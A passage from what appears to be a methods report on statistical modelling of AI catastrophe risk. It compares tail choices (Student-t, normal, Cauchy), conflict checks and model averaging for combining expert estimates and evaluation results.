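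Light tails with a conflict check are closest to current practice, since the cyber models use bounded distributions and experts review their estimates. In the example, the check would flag the gap between 1% and 30% as a surprise with a probability below 1%. People would then investigate and might find that the two figures refer to different kinds of catastrophe. The check is less useful when nobody has time to investigate or when the model updates automatically. If the investigation finds no explanation, the analyst has to choose again between light and heavy tails.

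Jackson and colleagues favour comparing several models instead of searching for a single best one. They point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how well it has predicted past weather. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so an analyst who averaged the seven rows of the table would have to invent the weights. Reporting the rows separately is more honest, and it may be enough for a decision. If a regulator wanted to keep the probability of catastrophe below 1%, the posterior mean would be too high in every row. If the limit were 10%, whether the mean fell below it would depend on the tails, so the regulator would know to investigate those next.

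The evidence for all the options comes mostly from simulations and other fields. It shows how each kind of tail behaves, but not how often AI experts or evaluations are badly wrong, which an analyst needs to know to choose between these options.

On that evidence, Student-t distributions with three to five degrees of freedom seem the best starting point for expert judgement and for risk models built largely from it. Confirmed events should have lighter-tailed errors and a stated rate of false reports. Evaluations that find no danger need an explicit probability that they all share the same failure. Analysts should run a conflict check first, and also publish the results with normal and Cauchy tails. Researchers could try to measure directly two very important numbers that these defaults leave open: how often evaluations miss a capability that a system has, and how far apart independent teams'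 risk estimates are when they model the same scenario.
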